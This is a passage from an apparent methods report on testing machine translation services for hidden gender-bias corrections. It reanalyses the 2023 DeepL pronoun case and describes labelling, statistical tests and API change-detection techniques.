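Human annotators can judge the whole sentence, but they need written rules. Rescigno and colleagues label an Italian word only if its form shows gender. They label *reattive* ("reactive") because it is feminine, but *sensibili* ("sensitive") has one form for both genders, so they leave it unlabeled even when the sentence is about women. They also count masculine forms as masculine, not neutral. Under these rules, TowerInstruct gave a gender to 250 people or groups whose gender the English did not specify, 215 of them masculine.

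Morphological tools, which analyse the form of words, are faster. Stanovsky and colleagues used software to match each English occupation to its translation and then read the gender from the word's ending or article. Native speakers checked samples from every system and language. The software agreed with them on 87% of the labels on average, and the speakers agreed with each other on 90%. The software's mistakes clustered in particular words, such as French and Italian *l'*, which precedes both masculine and feminine nouns, and the Hebrew words for a male and a female baker, which have the same spelling.

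An LLM can label text in many languages with little preparation, but it may report things that are not in the text. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues asked one to find occupations in translated texts and mark each as masculine, feminine or not clear. During development, it reported a "customer service representative" in a sentence that mentioned only a supplier and a call centre. They then required it to quote the words it relied on and discarded any occupation whose quoted words did not appear in the text.

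Hackenbuchner and colleagues directly compared human and LLM labels. People with native or near-native command of the target language labelled every translation as female, male, neutral or error, and GPT-4o labelled the same translations. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two labellers each mark 90% of translations as male, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is only 0.44.

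| System that translated | Greek | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Google Translate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| EuroLLM | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The Dutch figures are low because the human annotators and GPT-4o followed different conventions. Many Dutch job titles apply to people of any gender. The annotators labeled these titles neutral if the main Dutch dictionary did, while GPT-4o labeled most of them male. If a tester used GPT-4o to label a first round of Dutch translations and people to label the second, the provider would appear to have replaced masculine forms with neutral ones throughout its Dutch translations.

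Labelling may become less accurate when a provider moves from a standard translation model to an LLM, even if the tester changes nothing. For Greek, kappa was 0.85 on DeepL's translations but 0.51 on GPT-4o's.

This could look like a correction. Let *m* be the true share of masculine translations, *a* the share of those that the labeller recognises, and *b* the share of other translations that it wrongly labels masculine. The measured share is *am* + *b*(1 − *m*), which is 86.5% when *m* = 0.9, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.1. If the service then starts to use wording that the labeller recognises less reliably, and *a* falls to 0.8, the measured share drops to 73%, although the service still makes 90% of its translations masculine.

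Mistranslations need their own label for the same reason. Hackenbuchner and colleagues chose "stable" as a stereotypically male adjective but found that it made masculine translations less likely than any other adjective did. The systems had often translated it as a place for horses, and the annotators had marked those sentences as errors.

To guard against such effects, the tester should mix the translations from both rounds, hide their dates and label them all by the same rules. People should check a random sample from each round separately, because an average over both could hide a fall in accuracy.

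### Forms that are neither masculine nor feminine

A two-way label hides one of the most likely corrections, a move to "he or she". Suppose a service gives 80 "he" and 20 "she" in the first round, then 80 "he" and 20 "he or she" in the second. A tester who counts only "he" will see no change. A tester who discards everything except "he" and "she" will see the masculine share rise from 80% to 100% and may conclude that the service has become more biased. To see that "he or she" replaced "she", the tester has to count each form separately.

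Researchers have treated neutral forms differently. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues left them out of their bias score, partly because the systems preserved the ambiguity in fewer than 15% of cases on average. Leaving them out may be reasonable for comparing systems, but a search for corrections needs to include them. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) works with feminine, masculine and neutral versions of translations from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian.

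For English output, the tester should use at least seven labels: "he", "she", both genders ("he or she", "he/she"), singular "they" or "one", "you", no pronoun, and error. The labeling script must search for the combined forms first, because "he or she" also contains "she".

Confusion between these labels may have affected published results. *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests* lists 236 cases of "he or she" and 4 of "she" in its DeepL translations. *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations* lists 240 cases of "she" and none of "he or she" in what it describes as the same dataset. A script that recorded "he or she" as "she" would turn the first set of counts into the second. The later paper relies on its own count when it reports a change at DeepL in 2023.

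### A sample plan

This plan tests one service on Finnish into English, with single-sentence API requests as the main route and documents as a second series.

The tester chooses 40 occupations, some dominated by men, some by women and some mixed, and writes six probes for each, 240 in total. The six are a basic sentence, a version with a synonym, one with an adjective, one with a lowercase first letter, and two longer sentences, one with the occupation at the start and one with it at the end. Another 20 probes serve as checks. Ten are in the plural, and ten include the person's gender in the source text.

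| Step in one round | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 40 × 6 + 20 | 260 |
| Single-sentence requests | 260 probes × 10 repeats × 3 days | 7,800 |
| Document requests | 10 shuffled files × 3 days, each with all 260 probes | 30 |
| Requests to the service | 7,800 + 30 | 7,830 |
| Runs of the control model | 260 probes × 1 run × 3 days | 780 |
| Translations to label | 7,800 + 7,800 + 780 | 16,380 |

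Each probe gets 30 single-sentence repeats. If the service uses "he or she" for a given probe 10% of the time, and the repeats are independent, the chance of missing it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. With ten repeats, it would be about 35%. The control model needs only one run a day, to confirm that its output stays the same.

A script can assign most of the labels. Two people then check 300 random translations from each route, along with every case the script could not classify. A second round some months later repeats everything with the same 260 probes, which brings the total to 15,660 requests to the service. A tester with a smaller budget should drop the document series and some of the repeats before cutting occupations, because 40 occupations with 30 repeats each would represent the service as a whole better than 20 with 60.

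## Testing for a change over time, and the DeepL case of 2023

A tester with two rounds of labelled translations wants to know whether the service's choices changed by more than they usually vary from run to run. Barclay and Sami made this comparison for DeepL in *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*. They reported that its pronouns changed between June and October 2023, and they suspected a new rule against gender bias. However, an earlier count of some of the same translations contradicts their figures. Most likely, a script recorded "he or she" as "she" in the first two runs, and DeepL's pronouns hardly changed.

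### Three runs of 56 sentences

In *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, Treude and Hata put 56 software-development tasks into English sentences that all began "As a software engineer, she". They had DeepL translate the whole list into Finnish and back 100 times, in a different order each time, which gave 5,600 results. The files in their public repository date from March 2023.

Barclay and Sami repeated the experiment in June and October. They published these counts for the three runs:

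| Pronoun in the English | March 2023 | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4,490 | 4,491 | 4,540 |
| he/she | 842 | 849 | 813 |
| he or she | 0 | 0 | 234 |
| she | 240 | 244 | 3 |
| they | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| you | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| none | 21 | 14 | 6 |

The March and June results were almost the same. By October, "she" had nearly vanished, and about as many cases of "he or she" had appeared. "He" rose by only 1%. The sentence "As a software engineer, she elicits requirements" had 43 cases of "she" in March and none in October.

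Barclay and Sami thought DeepL might have trained its model further, but considered it more likely that the company had recently added a heuristic (a simple rule) to make "he or she" more common. Their view is understandable, because further training would probably have changed how often the other pronouns appeared too, and the table shows that they hardly changed. DeepL's API changelog for those months lists neither a rule nor a new model.

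### A second count of the March translations

Treude and Hata's own count of the March translations has "he or she" in almost all the cases where the later paper has "she". Their figures for "he" and "he/she" match the table above. For the sentence about eliciting requirements, they list 43 cases of "he or she", 51 of "he/she", 6 of "he" and none of "she".

Their March count looks very much like the October one:

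| Pronoun in the English | March, counted by Treude and Hata | October, counted by Barclay and Sami |
|---|---|---|
| he | 4,490 | 4,540 |
| he/she | 842 | 813 |
| he or she | 236 | 234 |
| she | 4 | 3 |
| everything else | 28 | 10 |

Only one of the two March counts can be right, and the evidence favours the earlier one. A script that looks for "she" can easily count "he or she" as "she", but no equally simple mistake would make it count "she" as "he or she". If the script split sentences at the spaces, it would have treated "he/she" as a single word, which would explain why the two teams agree on that form.

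Barclay and Sami's own text also suggests this. They criticise the earlier study for adding "he/she" and "he or she" to its female total but not to its male total. That criticism makes little sense if the March translations contained no "he or she". Counting the combined forms as female also explains why the earlier paper's title pairs "she" with eliciting requirements. The pairing holds only under that count, which makes 94 of the 100 translations female.

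The June run is harder to check, because only one team counted it. If its 244 cases of "she" were real, DeepL would have used "he or she" in March, switched to "she" by June and switched back by October, each time in about 240 translations and with little effect on anything else. It is far more likely that the same script mislabelled the March and June runs and the researchers used a better one in October.

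Rereading the translations would settle the matter, if someone kept them. Barclay and Sami describe a script that extracted the pronoun from each output and stored it with the sentence's number. If they saved nothing else, nobody can relabel the June run.

Repeating the experiment would not settle the question, because DeepL launched a new translation model in 2024. No one seems to have published a later repetition on DeepL. Hackenbuchner and colleagues tested DeepL in 2025, but from English into other languages, so their results do not show which pronouns DeepL uses when translating into English.

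### Why the measure of variation stayed the same

Instead of counting any one pronoun as proof of bias, Barclay and Sami measured how much the pronoun varies when DeepL translates the same sentence repeatedly. For this they adapted the coefficient of unalikeability, which is the share of pairs of observations that differ. With *n* translations of a sentence, of which *n*ₖ have pronoun *k*, the coefficient is

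*u* = 1 − Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The coefficient is 0 if every translation has the same pronoun. With 100 translations and seven possible labels, it cannot exceed 0.866, so the researchers divide it by 0.866 to get an adjusted coefficient that runs from 0 to 1.

If 43 of a sentence's 100 translations have "she" and 57 have "he", the pronouns differ in 2 × 43 × 57 = 4,902 of the 100 × 99 = 9,900 ordered pairs of translations. The coefficient is 0.495, or 0.57 after adjustment. If every "she" becomes "he or she", the groups still contain 43 and 57 translations, so the adjusted coefficient doesn't change.

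Other changes would affect the coefficient. If only 23 of the 43 became "he or she", it would rise to 0.68, because there would be three groups instead of two. It would fall if the new form were already common. For example, with 43 "he or she", 51 "he/she" and 6 "he", the coefficient is 0.64, and changing every "he or she" to "he/she" would reduce it to 0.13.

Across the 56 sentences, the October coefficients correlated strongly with those from March (0.936) and June (0.953). Barclay and Sami concluded that their measure is robust because it stayed stable while DeepL's behaviour changed. But a one-for-one change of label cannot affect the coefficient, so the high correlations are consistent with either DeepL making the change with a rule or the researchers making it with a script. They are evidence against a broad retraining, which would probably have changed which sentences vary and by how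 much.

The paper does not give the correlation between March and June, which would show how closely two runs agree when, according to the paper, nothing has changed. Without it, readers cannot tell whether 0.936 is as high as the correlation normally gets or slightly low.

The earlier counts of "she" in each sentence correlated only weakly with the October counts (0.087 and 0.055). The paper presents this as a sign of how much the update had disrupted the use of "she". But October had only three cases of "she" in 5,600 translations, so almost any earlier pattern would have given a low correlation.

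Treude and Hata's counts for the sentence about submitting changes are 51, 26 and 23, which give an adjusted coefficient of 0.7225. This is exactly the highest value the later paper reports for March, so the two teams almost certainly analysed the same translations and labelled some of them differently.

### What the case would show if the change were real

Even if DeepL did write "she" in March and June, the evidence for a hidden rule would be incomplete. Barclay and Sami checked the results sentence by sentence and found that "he or she" had not replaced "she" uniformly. If a rule had rewritten every "she" as "he or she", each sentence should have about as many cases of "he or she" as it previously had of "she".

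The match would not be exact, though. If a sentence produces a pronoun 43% of the time and the repeats are independent, the pronoun's counts in two runs of 100 will differ by 14 or more about one time in 20. To judge whether the replacement was too uneven to have come from a rule, one would have to compare the October mismatches with those between March and June, a comparison the paper does not report.

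The run through Estonian produced 186 cases of "she", 331 of "he or she" and 2,021 of "he/she". The paper dates the last Finnish run to October 2023 but gives no date for the Estonian one. If both come from the same month, a rule that replaced "she" in all English output should have removed most of those 186 cases, so the rule would have had to apply to Finnish but not Estonian. If the Estonian run is older, it is not evidence about October. The script used for the Estonian run could evidently tell "she" from "he or she", since the results list them separately.

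Every sentence also names the same occupation, so a rule for software engineers, a rule for all occupations and a rule for any "she" that the source doesn't support would all have produced the same October results. The researchers could not easily vary the opening either. When they left out "As a software engineer" in an earlier trial, DeepL returned ungrammatical fragments, often with no pronoun.

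### Comparing the rounds

A comparison over time needs at least two runs from before the suspected change, because the difference between them shows how much the results vary without it. In Barclay and Sami's counts, the number of translations with "she" differed by 4 between March and June and by 241 between June and October. "She" appeared in 4.3% of all translations in March, 4.4% in June and 0.05% in October.

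The usual test for a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of translations and *p* is the share in both runs together. If the service has not changed and the translations are independent, *z* will lie outside the range from −2 to 2 about one time in 20. For "she" in March and October it is about 15, which chance could hardly produce. For "he or she", using Treude and Hata's count for March, it is 0.09.

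The same translations thus give either a very strong result or none, depending on who labelled them. A significance test accounts only for chance, so it doesn't protect against labelling errors, and more data would have made the wrong result look more certain.

Two earlier runs are also too few to estimate the noise well. The number of translations with "he" differed by 1 between March and June, then rose by 49 between June and October. That rise is unremarkable (*z* = 1.2) and looks enormous only because March and June happened to agree so closely. A better baseline would have four or five runs spread over several weeks, since runs on three consecutive days show daily variation but would miss a slow drift.

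Testing each pronoun separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. With seven labels and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30% if the tests were independent. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) tested many features of text at once and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For seven labels, it lowers the threshold from 5% to about 0.7%.

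They also used Fisher's method, which combines the results of several tests into one but requires the tests to be independent. Tests on pronouns aren't independent, because a translation that gains "he or she" has to lose some other label, so the method is unsuitable for them. A tester can avoid the problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the share of "he or she".

### Why 5,600 translations count for far fewer

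The *z* values above treat the 5,600 translations as independent, but the translations come from only 56 sentences, and some sentences produce a given pronoun much more often than others. In Treude and Hata's count, six sentences account for 151 of the 236 cases of "he or she".

This makes the experiment a much less precise measure of DeepL's habits. If the 5,600 translations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of "he or she" would run from 3.7% to 4.7%. If the six sentences contributed equally to the 151 cases and the other 50 contributed equally to the remaining 85, treating each sentence as one observation would give an interval from 2.3% to 6.1%, about as precise as 430 independent translations. The real counts are less even than this, so the experiment is equivalent to even fewer independent translations.

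Someone who wants to draw conclusions about similar sentences should therefore resample by sentence:

1. For each sentence, subtract the share of "he or she" in the first round from the share in the second.
2. Draw 56 sentences at random from the 56, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Do this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If that range excludes zero, the change probably extends beyond the sentences in the test.

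A related test estimates how often chance alone would produce a change as large as the observed one. For each sentence, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to swap all its translations between the two rounds, then recalculates the average difference. If "he or she" became more common in six sentences and did not change in the other 50, random swapping would give a difference at least that large, in either direction, only when all six changes pointed the same way. That happens 2 times in 2⁶, or about 3% of the time. Adding new sentences might lower that figure, but repeating each existing sentence another thousand times would not.

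Repeated translations of one sentence can still support a narrower claim. If "he or she" appears in none of 100 translations at first and in 43 of 100 later, the service has almost certainly changed how it translates that sentence, provided the repeats are independent.

The translations in the DeepL runs may not have been independent, because neighbouring sentences in the list affected the pronoun. An analyst who wants to know only whether DeepL changed on these sentences should keep each shuffled list whole and resample the 100 lists from each run.

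The right unit to resample depends on the claim. The sample plan for Finnish is meant to show how the service treats occupations, so the tester should resample whole occupations, with all their probes and repeats. The 56 DeepL sentences contain only one occupation, so resampling them can't support a claim about occupations in general.

### How often commercial models change without notice

A reported change is less surprising if services often change anyway. *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation* (2018) tested Google Translate and DeepL with the same 506 sentences on 5 October 2017 and 16 January 2018. On word forms and agreement, Google's score rose by 7% while DeepL's fell by 4.6%. On pure syntax, Google's score fell by 3.5% and DeepL's stayed the same. Ordinary updates can therefore improve one part of a service's grammar and worsen another within a few months.

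In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 large language model endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens (its log probabilities).

These log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, because the provider's hardware handles many requests together. The researchers therefore took the difference between each token's average log probability in one group of replies and in the next, then averaged these differences over all tokens. In controlled tests, they shuffled the replies between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. For the live services, they used a stricter rule, reporting a change only when the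 difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

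If a translation service changed at the same rate, the chance of at least one change between March and October would be about 40%. The comparison is loose because the rate comes from language models, not translation services. Still, it suggests that a change at DeepL in those seven months would not have been unusual, and that finding one would be weak evidence of a gender-bias correction.

The method detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it cannot identify their cause. On one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, just as labels can change without affecting the unalikeability coefficient. Chauvin and colleagues think the provider probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts text into tokens and back.

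### Detecting a change from the text alone

A service that returns text without probabilities needs a different test. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measure how much the replies in one collection differ from those in another, relative to the differences within each collection. They then shuffle the replies between the collections to see how large a difference to expect by chance.

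Later work found this test unreliable for small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used it to look for quantized models, whose numbers a provider stores less precisely to save money. With smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. They also found large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, apparently because the copies ran on different software. A positive result may therefore reflect a change of software rather than of model.

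Dima and colleagues took a simpler approach. They had five OpenAI models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. For each feature, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, not just their averages. Simple features were enough to tell the models apart. A tester could apply the same method to translations with the pronouns removed to see whether the rest of the wording changed too.

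The most efficient method so far uses inputs for which a model's two most likely output tokens are almost tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At the lowest temperature setting, both tokens appear in repeated requests if they are tied, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie so that one of them disappears. If one token is clearly ahead, a small change makes no visible difference.

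To find border inputs, the researchers sent each candidate prompt three times and kept those that produced more than one answer. They then collected 50 reference answers for each of these prompts and compared later answers with them. In tests on models they had altered themselves, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best rival text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. For a fixed number of requests, sending five prompts ten times each worked better than sending one prompt 50 times, which is another reason to prefer more sentences to more repeats.

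Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different model. Two more may be connected with another entry in the same changelog. For the other five, they cite no public notice.

In translation, the equivalent of a border input is a probe whose pronoun varies from one request to the next. The March sentence about eliciting requirements, whose translations split 43, 51 and 6 between three forms, would be a good choice if it varied the same way when sent alone. The sentence about writing artifacts would be a poor choice because at least 99 of its 100 translations had "he".

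Suppose a probe gives "he" half the time in spring and ten times out of ten in autumn. If the service has not changed and the repeats are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 99% "he" to 97%, a tester would need about 760 repeats in each round.

A tester could send a few probes whose translations vary every day, and repeat the full collection when the results shift. The tester should not use these probes to estimate how often the service chooses each pronoun, since they were picked for being unusual. Some will also have varied by chance when first tested and will look more stable afterwards, which could be mistaken for a change in the service. The tester should therefore collect a fresh set of reference translations after choosing the probes, as the 2026 study did with its 50 answers per prompt.

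## Testing for special treatment of particular occupation terms

A tester can look for an occupation term that the service treats differently from similar terms on the same day. This can reveal a correction that the provider made before the tester's first round, which a comparison over time cannot. For example, a provider that had received complaints about "lawyer" might have added a rule for that word and forgotten "attorney".

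The tester first compares the service with several control models, occupation by occupation, to find terms on which the service differs markedly from the controls. The tester then checks how the service translates each term's synonyms, plural and rarer variants. Many of the differences will have an ordinary explanation, often in the training text or the vocabulary of the target language.

### Comparing a service with control models

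The numbers in this example are invented. A tester uses one service and three control models to translate 20 English sentences about each of four occupations into French. None of the sentences indicates the person's gender. The table gives the number of masculine translations out of 20.

| Occupation (invented data) | Service | Control A | Control B | Control C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plumber | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
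| lawyer | 4 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| cashier | 9 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| nurse | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Every system translated the same sentences, so the tester can compare their outputs sentence by sentence. The service and control A disagree on 15 of the sentences about lawyers, and each time the service uses the feminine form. If the two systems had the same tendencies, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 15 going the same way would be 2 in 2¹⁵, or about 0.006%.

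The results for "cashier" show why one control is not enough. The service and control A differ on six sentences, again all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold. But control B makes cashiers masculine even less often than the service does, so the service's result is within the normal range for translation models.

Real models differ by at least this much. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) compares two open translation models, both tuned from Gemma2, on sentences in which "they" had replaced "he" or "she". In German, 89% of TowerPlus's gendered translations were masculine, compared with 69% of GemmaX2's. In Spanish, the figures were 93% and 73%. A tester who used TowerPlus as the only control would find far more feminine forms in GemmaX2 and might wrongly suspect a hidden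 correction.

### Why 436 tests give about 22 false alarms

Testing each of 436 occupations at the 5% level will produce about 22 false positives on average (436 × 0.05), even if the service and the control treat every occupation alike. If the tests are independent, the number will usually fall between 13 and 31. Readers therefore can't interpret a report that a service "treats 25 occupations differently" unless they know how many occupations were tested.

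Real corrections would be hard to pick out from such a list. If a provider had corrected ten of the 436 occupations and the test flagged eight of them, it would also flag about 21 of the other 426, so nearly three quarters of the flagged occupations would be false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each occupation to 0.05 / 436, or about 0.011%. The 15 one-way disagreements about lawyers pass it, while 14 would narrowly fail. The experiment therefore needs at least 15 sentences per occupation. With ten, even a complete reversal from masculine to feminine could happen by chance 0.2% of the time, so no occupation could pass.

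Treating the first round as a shortlist and retesting the flagged occupations at the 5% level often requires fewer translations. Only about one of the 22 false alarms should be flagged again. The second round needs new sentences because quirks of wording in the old ones may have caused the false alarms.

The figure of 22 is only a guide. Two systems that always translate "plumber" as masculine cannot differ on it, so such occupations produce no false alarms. But models trained on different texts do differ on many occupations, and with enough sentences the test will flag those differences even at a stricter threshold. The tester also has to check whether the service differs from the controls more than the controls differ from each other.

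### Google Translate beside open models

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built GAMBIT, the test set with the widest coverage of occupations so far. It covers 436 occupation groups from the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which statistical offices use to sort jobs. The researchers searched over 250,000 real texts but found usable examples for only 43 groups. They then had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations, about 22 texts per group. Specialists in gender studies, social policy and sociology discarded any text that was not fluent or that revealed the person's gender.

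Their bias score, GRAPE, is the (*p* − *r*) / *r* described earlier, where *p* is the share of masculine translations and *r* the reference share. Rearranging gives the masculine share, *p* = *r*(1 + GRAPE). The larger of two versions of NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, scored 0.66 in French against a reference share of 0.5, so its masculine share was 0.5 × 1.66, or 83%.

The next table shows the converted scores for Google Translate, both versions of NLLB and M2M100, another open model from Meta. The last two columns cover only occupations that people rated as feminine in a 1975 survey.

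| Masculine share | French, all | Greek, all | French, "feminine" jobs | Greek, "feminine" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 96% | 98.5% | 54.5% | 73% |
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 96% | 95.5% | 53.5% | 57% |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 83% | 79% | 40.5% | 57% |
| M2M100 | 97% | 97.5% | 71% | 67% |

These averages show no sign that Google pushed its translations towards feminine forms. In French its results almost match those of the smaller NLLB model, and in Greek it is the most masculine of the four. But the averages could still hide corrections to a short list of words. If Google had completely reversed five of the 436 groups, its overall masculine share would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

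Consistently choosing one gender doesn't indicate a rule either. In Greek, Google used one gender in more than 80% of the texts for 427 of the 436 groups. M2M100 did so for 424 and the smaller NLLB model for 413, and anyone can run those two models without a hidden processing step. As the opening section explained, searching for the most probable translation can by itself turn a moderate preference into a fixed one.

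Google's count in French is lower, at 321, but this probably does not mean it was more balanced in French. The paper lists another six groups with a fairly even split. The remaining 109 should fall between the two categories, with the less common gender in 20% to 30% of texts. If they all did, and the groups had about equal numbers of texts, Google's overall masculine share would be at most about 95%, but the paper's score implies 96%. Some groups are therefore apparently missing from the French count, and the paper does not explain why.

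The paper also reports how closely the systems agree about which groups are more masculine. In French, Google's correlation with the smaller NLLB model is 0.84, while the two NLLB models correlate at only 0.46 with each other. Using the larger NLLB model as a control would therefore make many more occupations in Google's output look unusual than using the smaller one. A search for corrections would naturally start with the groups on which Google differs most from all the open models, but the paper does not list them.

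### Secretaries, housekeepers and the choice of reference

Most of the six systems that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues tested, four of which are open models, used masculine forms for secretaries in French. A reversed stereotype like this looks more suspicious than a rigid one, because a provider could have overcorrected a feminine stereotype. But since most of the systems shared the tendency, a secret rule at any one company isn't needed to explain it.

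The name of the GAMBIT group, "Administrative and Specialised Secretaries", is also misleading. In the ISCO system, this group includes office supervisors as well as legal and medical secretaries, but general secretaries belong to another group. The GAMBIT result is therefore compatible with *Gender bias in machine learning* (2025), which shares several authors with the GAMBIT paper and reports that Google Translate, ChatGPT and DeepL all translate "secretary" as feminine in French and Greek. A tester has to test the exact term before claiming that a service treats it specially.

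Whether a translation looks reversed depends on the benchmark. Farkas and Németh translated their Hungarian occupations into English in April 2020 with Google's document function, which gave a single pronoun per sentence. They counted a pronoun as wrong if it did not match the majority gender in that occupation. By this standard, Google was wrong for 35% of occupations when compared with the Hungarian census and for 44% of occupational categories when compared with American labour statistics.

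In a survey of 1,000 Hungarians, 200 people rated how masculine or feminine each of 100 jobs seemed. Google's pronoun conflicted with public perception for 20 of the jobs and with the census for 30. For at least ten jobs, therefore, the pronoun conflicted with the census but matched public perception. One would expect this of a system that learns from texts, since people write according to their perceptions, so it gives no reason to suspect intervention.

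Even good reference data can be too coarse to test individual occupation terms. Google translated "dancer" with "she" and "choreographer" with "he", although both belong to a census category in which 58% of workers are women. The census has no separate figures for the two jobs, so it cannot show whether either pronoun differs from the gender of most workers in that job.

Scores that divide by the reference also exaggerate some terms. Farkas and Németh compared Google's error with that of the best translator that always uses one pronoun per occupation. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians are women, so "she" would misrepresent 27% of them. Google uses "he", which misrepresents 73%, so its score is (73 − 27) / 27, or 1.7. When almost everyone in a job has the same gender, the divisor is close to zero and the score can be very large; the highest they found was 173.

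*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, a 2026 Basque benchmark, shows the same effect. It tested 15 systems on 1,827 Basque sentences, and housekeepers had the highest GRAPE score of any occupation in Spanish, at 23.4. Men are only 3.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, so about 85% of the translations were masculine (0.035 × 24.4, the score plus one). Tailors scored only 12.4, but about 98% of their translations were masculine because men make up 7.3% of tailors. Ranking terms by the percentage of masculine translations keeps a shortlist of unusual terms from filling up with jobs that have very few men.

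Converting the scores also shows that the printed score for cashiers in Spanish (6.9), the printed share of women in the job (86.8%), or both must be wrong. With 86.8% women, the highest possible score is 6.6, which occurs when every translation is masculine.

The benchmark results show no evidence of special treatment by Google. The correlation between Google's choices in Spanish and the Basque labour statistics is 0.39, between those of the open models MADLAD-400 (0.385) and NLLB (0.44). Systems differed especially on housekeepers, but with open and commercial models on both sides. GPT-5 and the open models NLLB and Latxa were closer to the labour statistics, while Claude, DeepSeek and the Basque service Elia were further away.

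It also shows that apparent feminine corrections can come from translation errors. MADLAD-400 gave an unusually high share of feminine forms for *ertzain*, a Basque police officer, because it often translated the word as *la Ertzaintza*, the grammatically feminine name of the police force. In ten cases, a system used feminine forms more than twice as often as the statistics would predict, and most of these came from similar mistranslations or ambiguous words.

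### Comparing a suspicious term with its relatives

In the invented example, the tester wants to know why the service uses feminine forms for lawyers. The tester next puts related terms into the same 20 sentences and translates them with both the service and control A.

| English term (invented data) | Expected French noun | Service, masculine out of 20 | Control A, masculine out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
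| lawyer | *avocat / avocate* | 4 | 19 |
| attorney | *avocat / avocate* | 19 | 19 |
| lawyers | *avocats / avocates* | 20 | 20 |
| tax lawyer | *avocat / avocate fiscaliste* | 5 | 19 |
| laywer (misspelled) | *avocat / avocate* | 18 | 19 |

"Attorney" is the most informative comparison for "lawyer" because both translate to the same French noun, *avocat*. The service uses the masculine in 19 of the 20 sentences for "attorney" but in only 4 for "lawyer". The control uses it equally often for both, so the gap probably doesn't come from a difference in how the two English words are used. A rule attached to *avocat* would have affected the translations of both words, which suggests that the service's behavior depends on the English word "lawyer".

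The results for the plural and the misspelling help narrow down the possible causes. A rule that matches the exact word "lawyer" would miss both but would catch "tax lawyer". Further training on sentences about female lawyers would probably also have affected related terms, giving perhaps 12 masculine translations for "attorney" and 14 for the plural. A sharp difference in results between near-identical terms is the best evidence of a word-level correction that a tester can get from a single round.

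If a service corrected gender for "lawyer" but not for the misspelling "laywer", that would not prove that the provider changes the finished translation. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) describes a method that removes gender associations from a translation model's internal representations of words. The method improved gender accuracy most when it was applied only to professions that the model stores as a single token. Common words are more likely to be single tokens, while models usually split rare and misspelled words into pieces. A provider that used this method could therefore produce the same difference without any rule that edits the output.

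Longer variants such as "tax lawyer" need a control because extra words alone can change the gender of the translated pronoun. When Farkas and Németh added "very bad" before the occupation, the share of "she" in Google's translations fell from 21% to 9%, and adding "good" lowered it to 16%. The pronoun almost never changed from "he" to "she". A tester who compared "lawyer" with "very bad lawyer" might mistake this general effect for a rule about lawyers.

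Some terms have one fixed gender because of the target language's vocabulary. Manna and colleagues show two Italian translations by ChatGPT, from July 2026, of sentences in which "he" or "she" refers to a housekeeper. Both use the feminine *la governante*, even where the English has "he". The masculine *il governante* normally means a ruler, so the model had no simple masculine form of the same noun. Before suspecting a correction, the tester should check in a dictionary that both forms exist and mean the same job.

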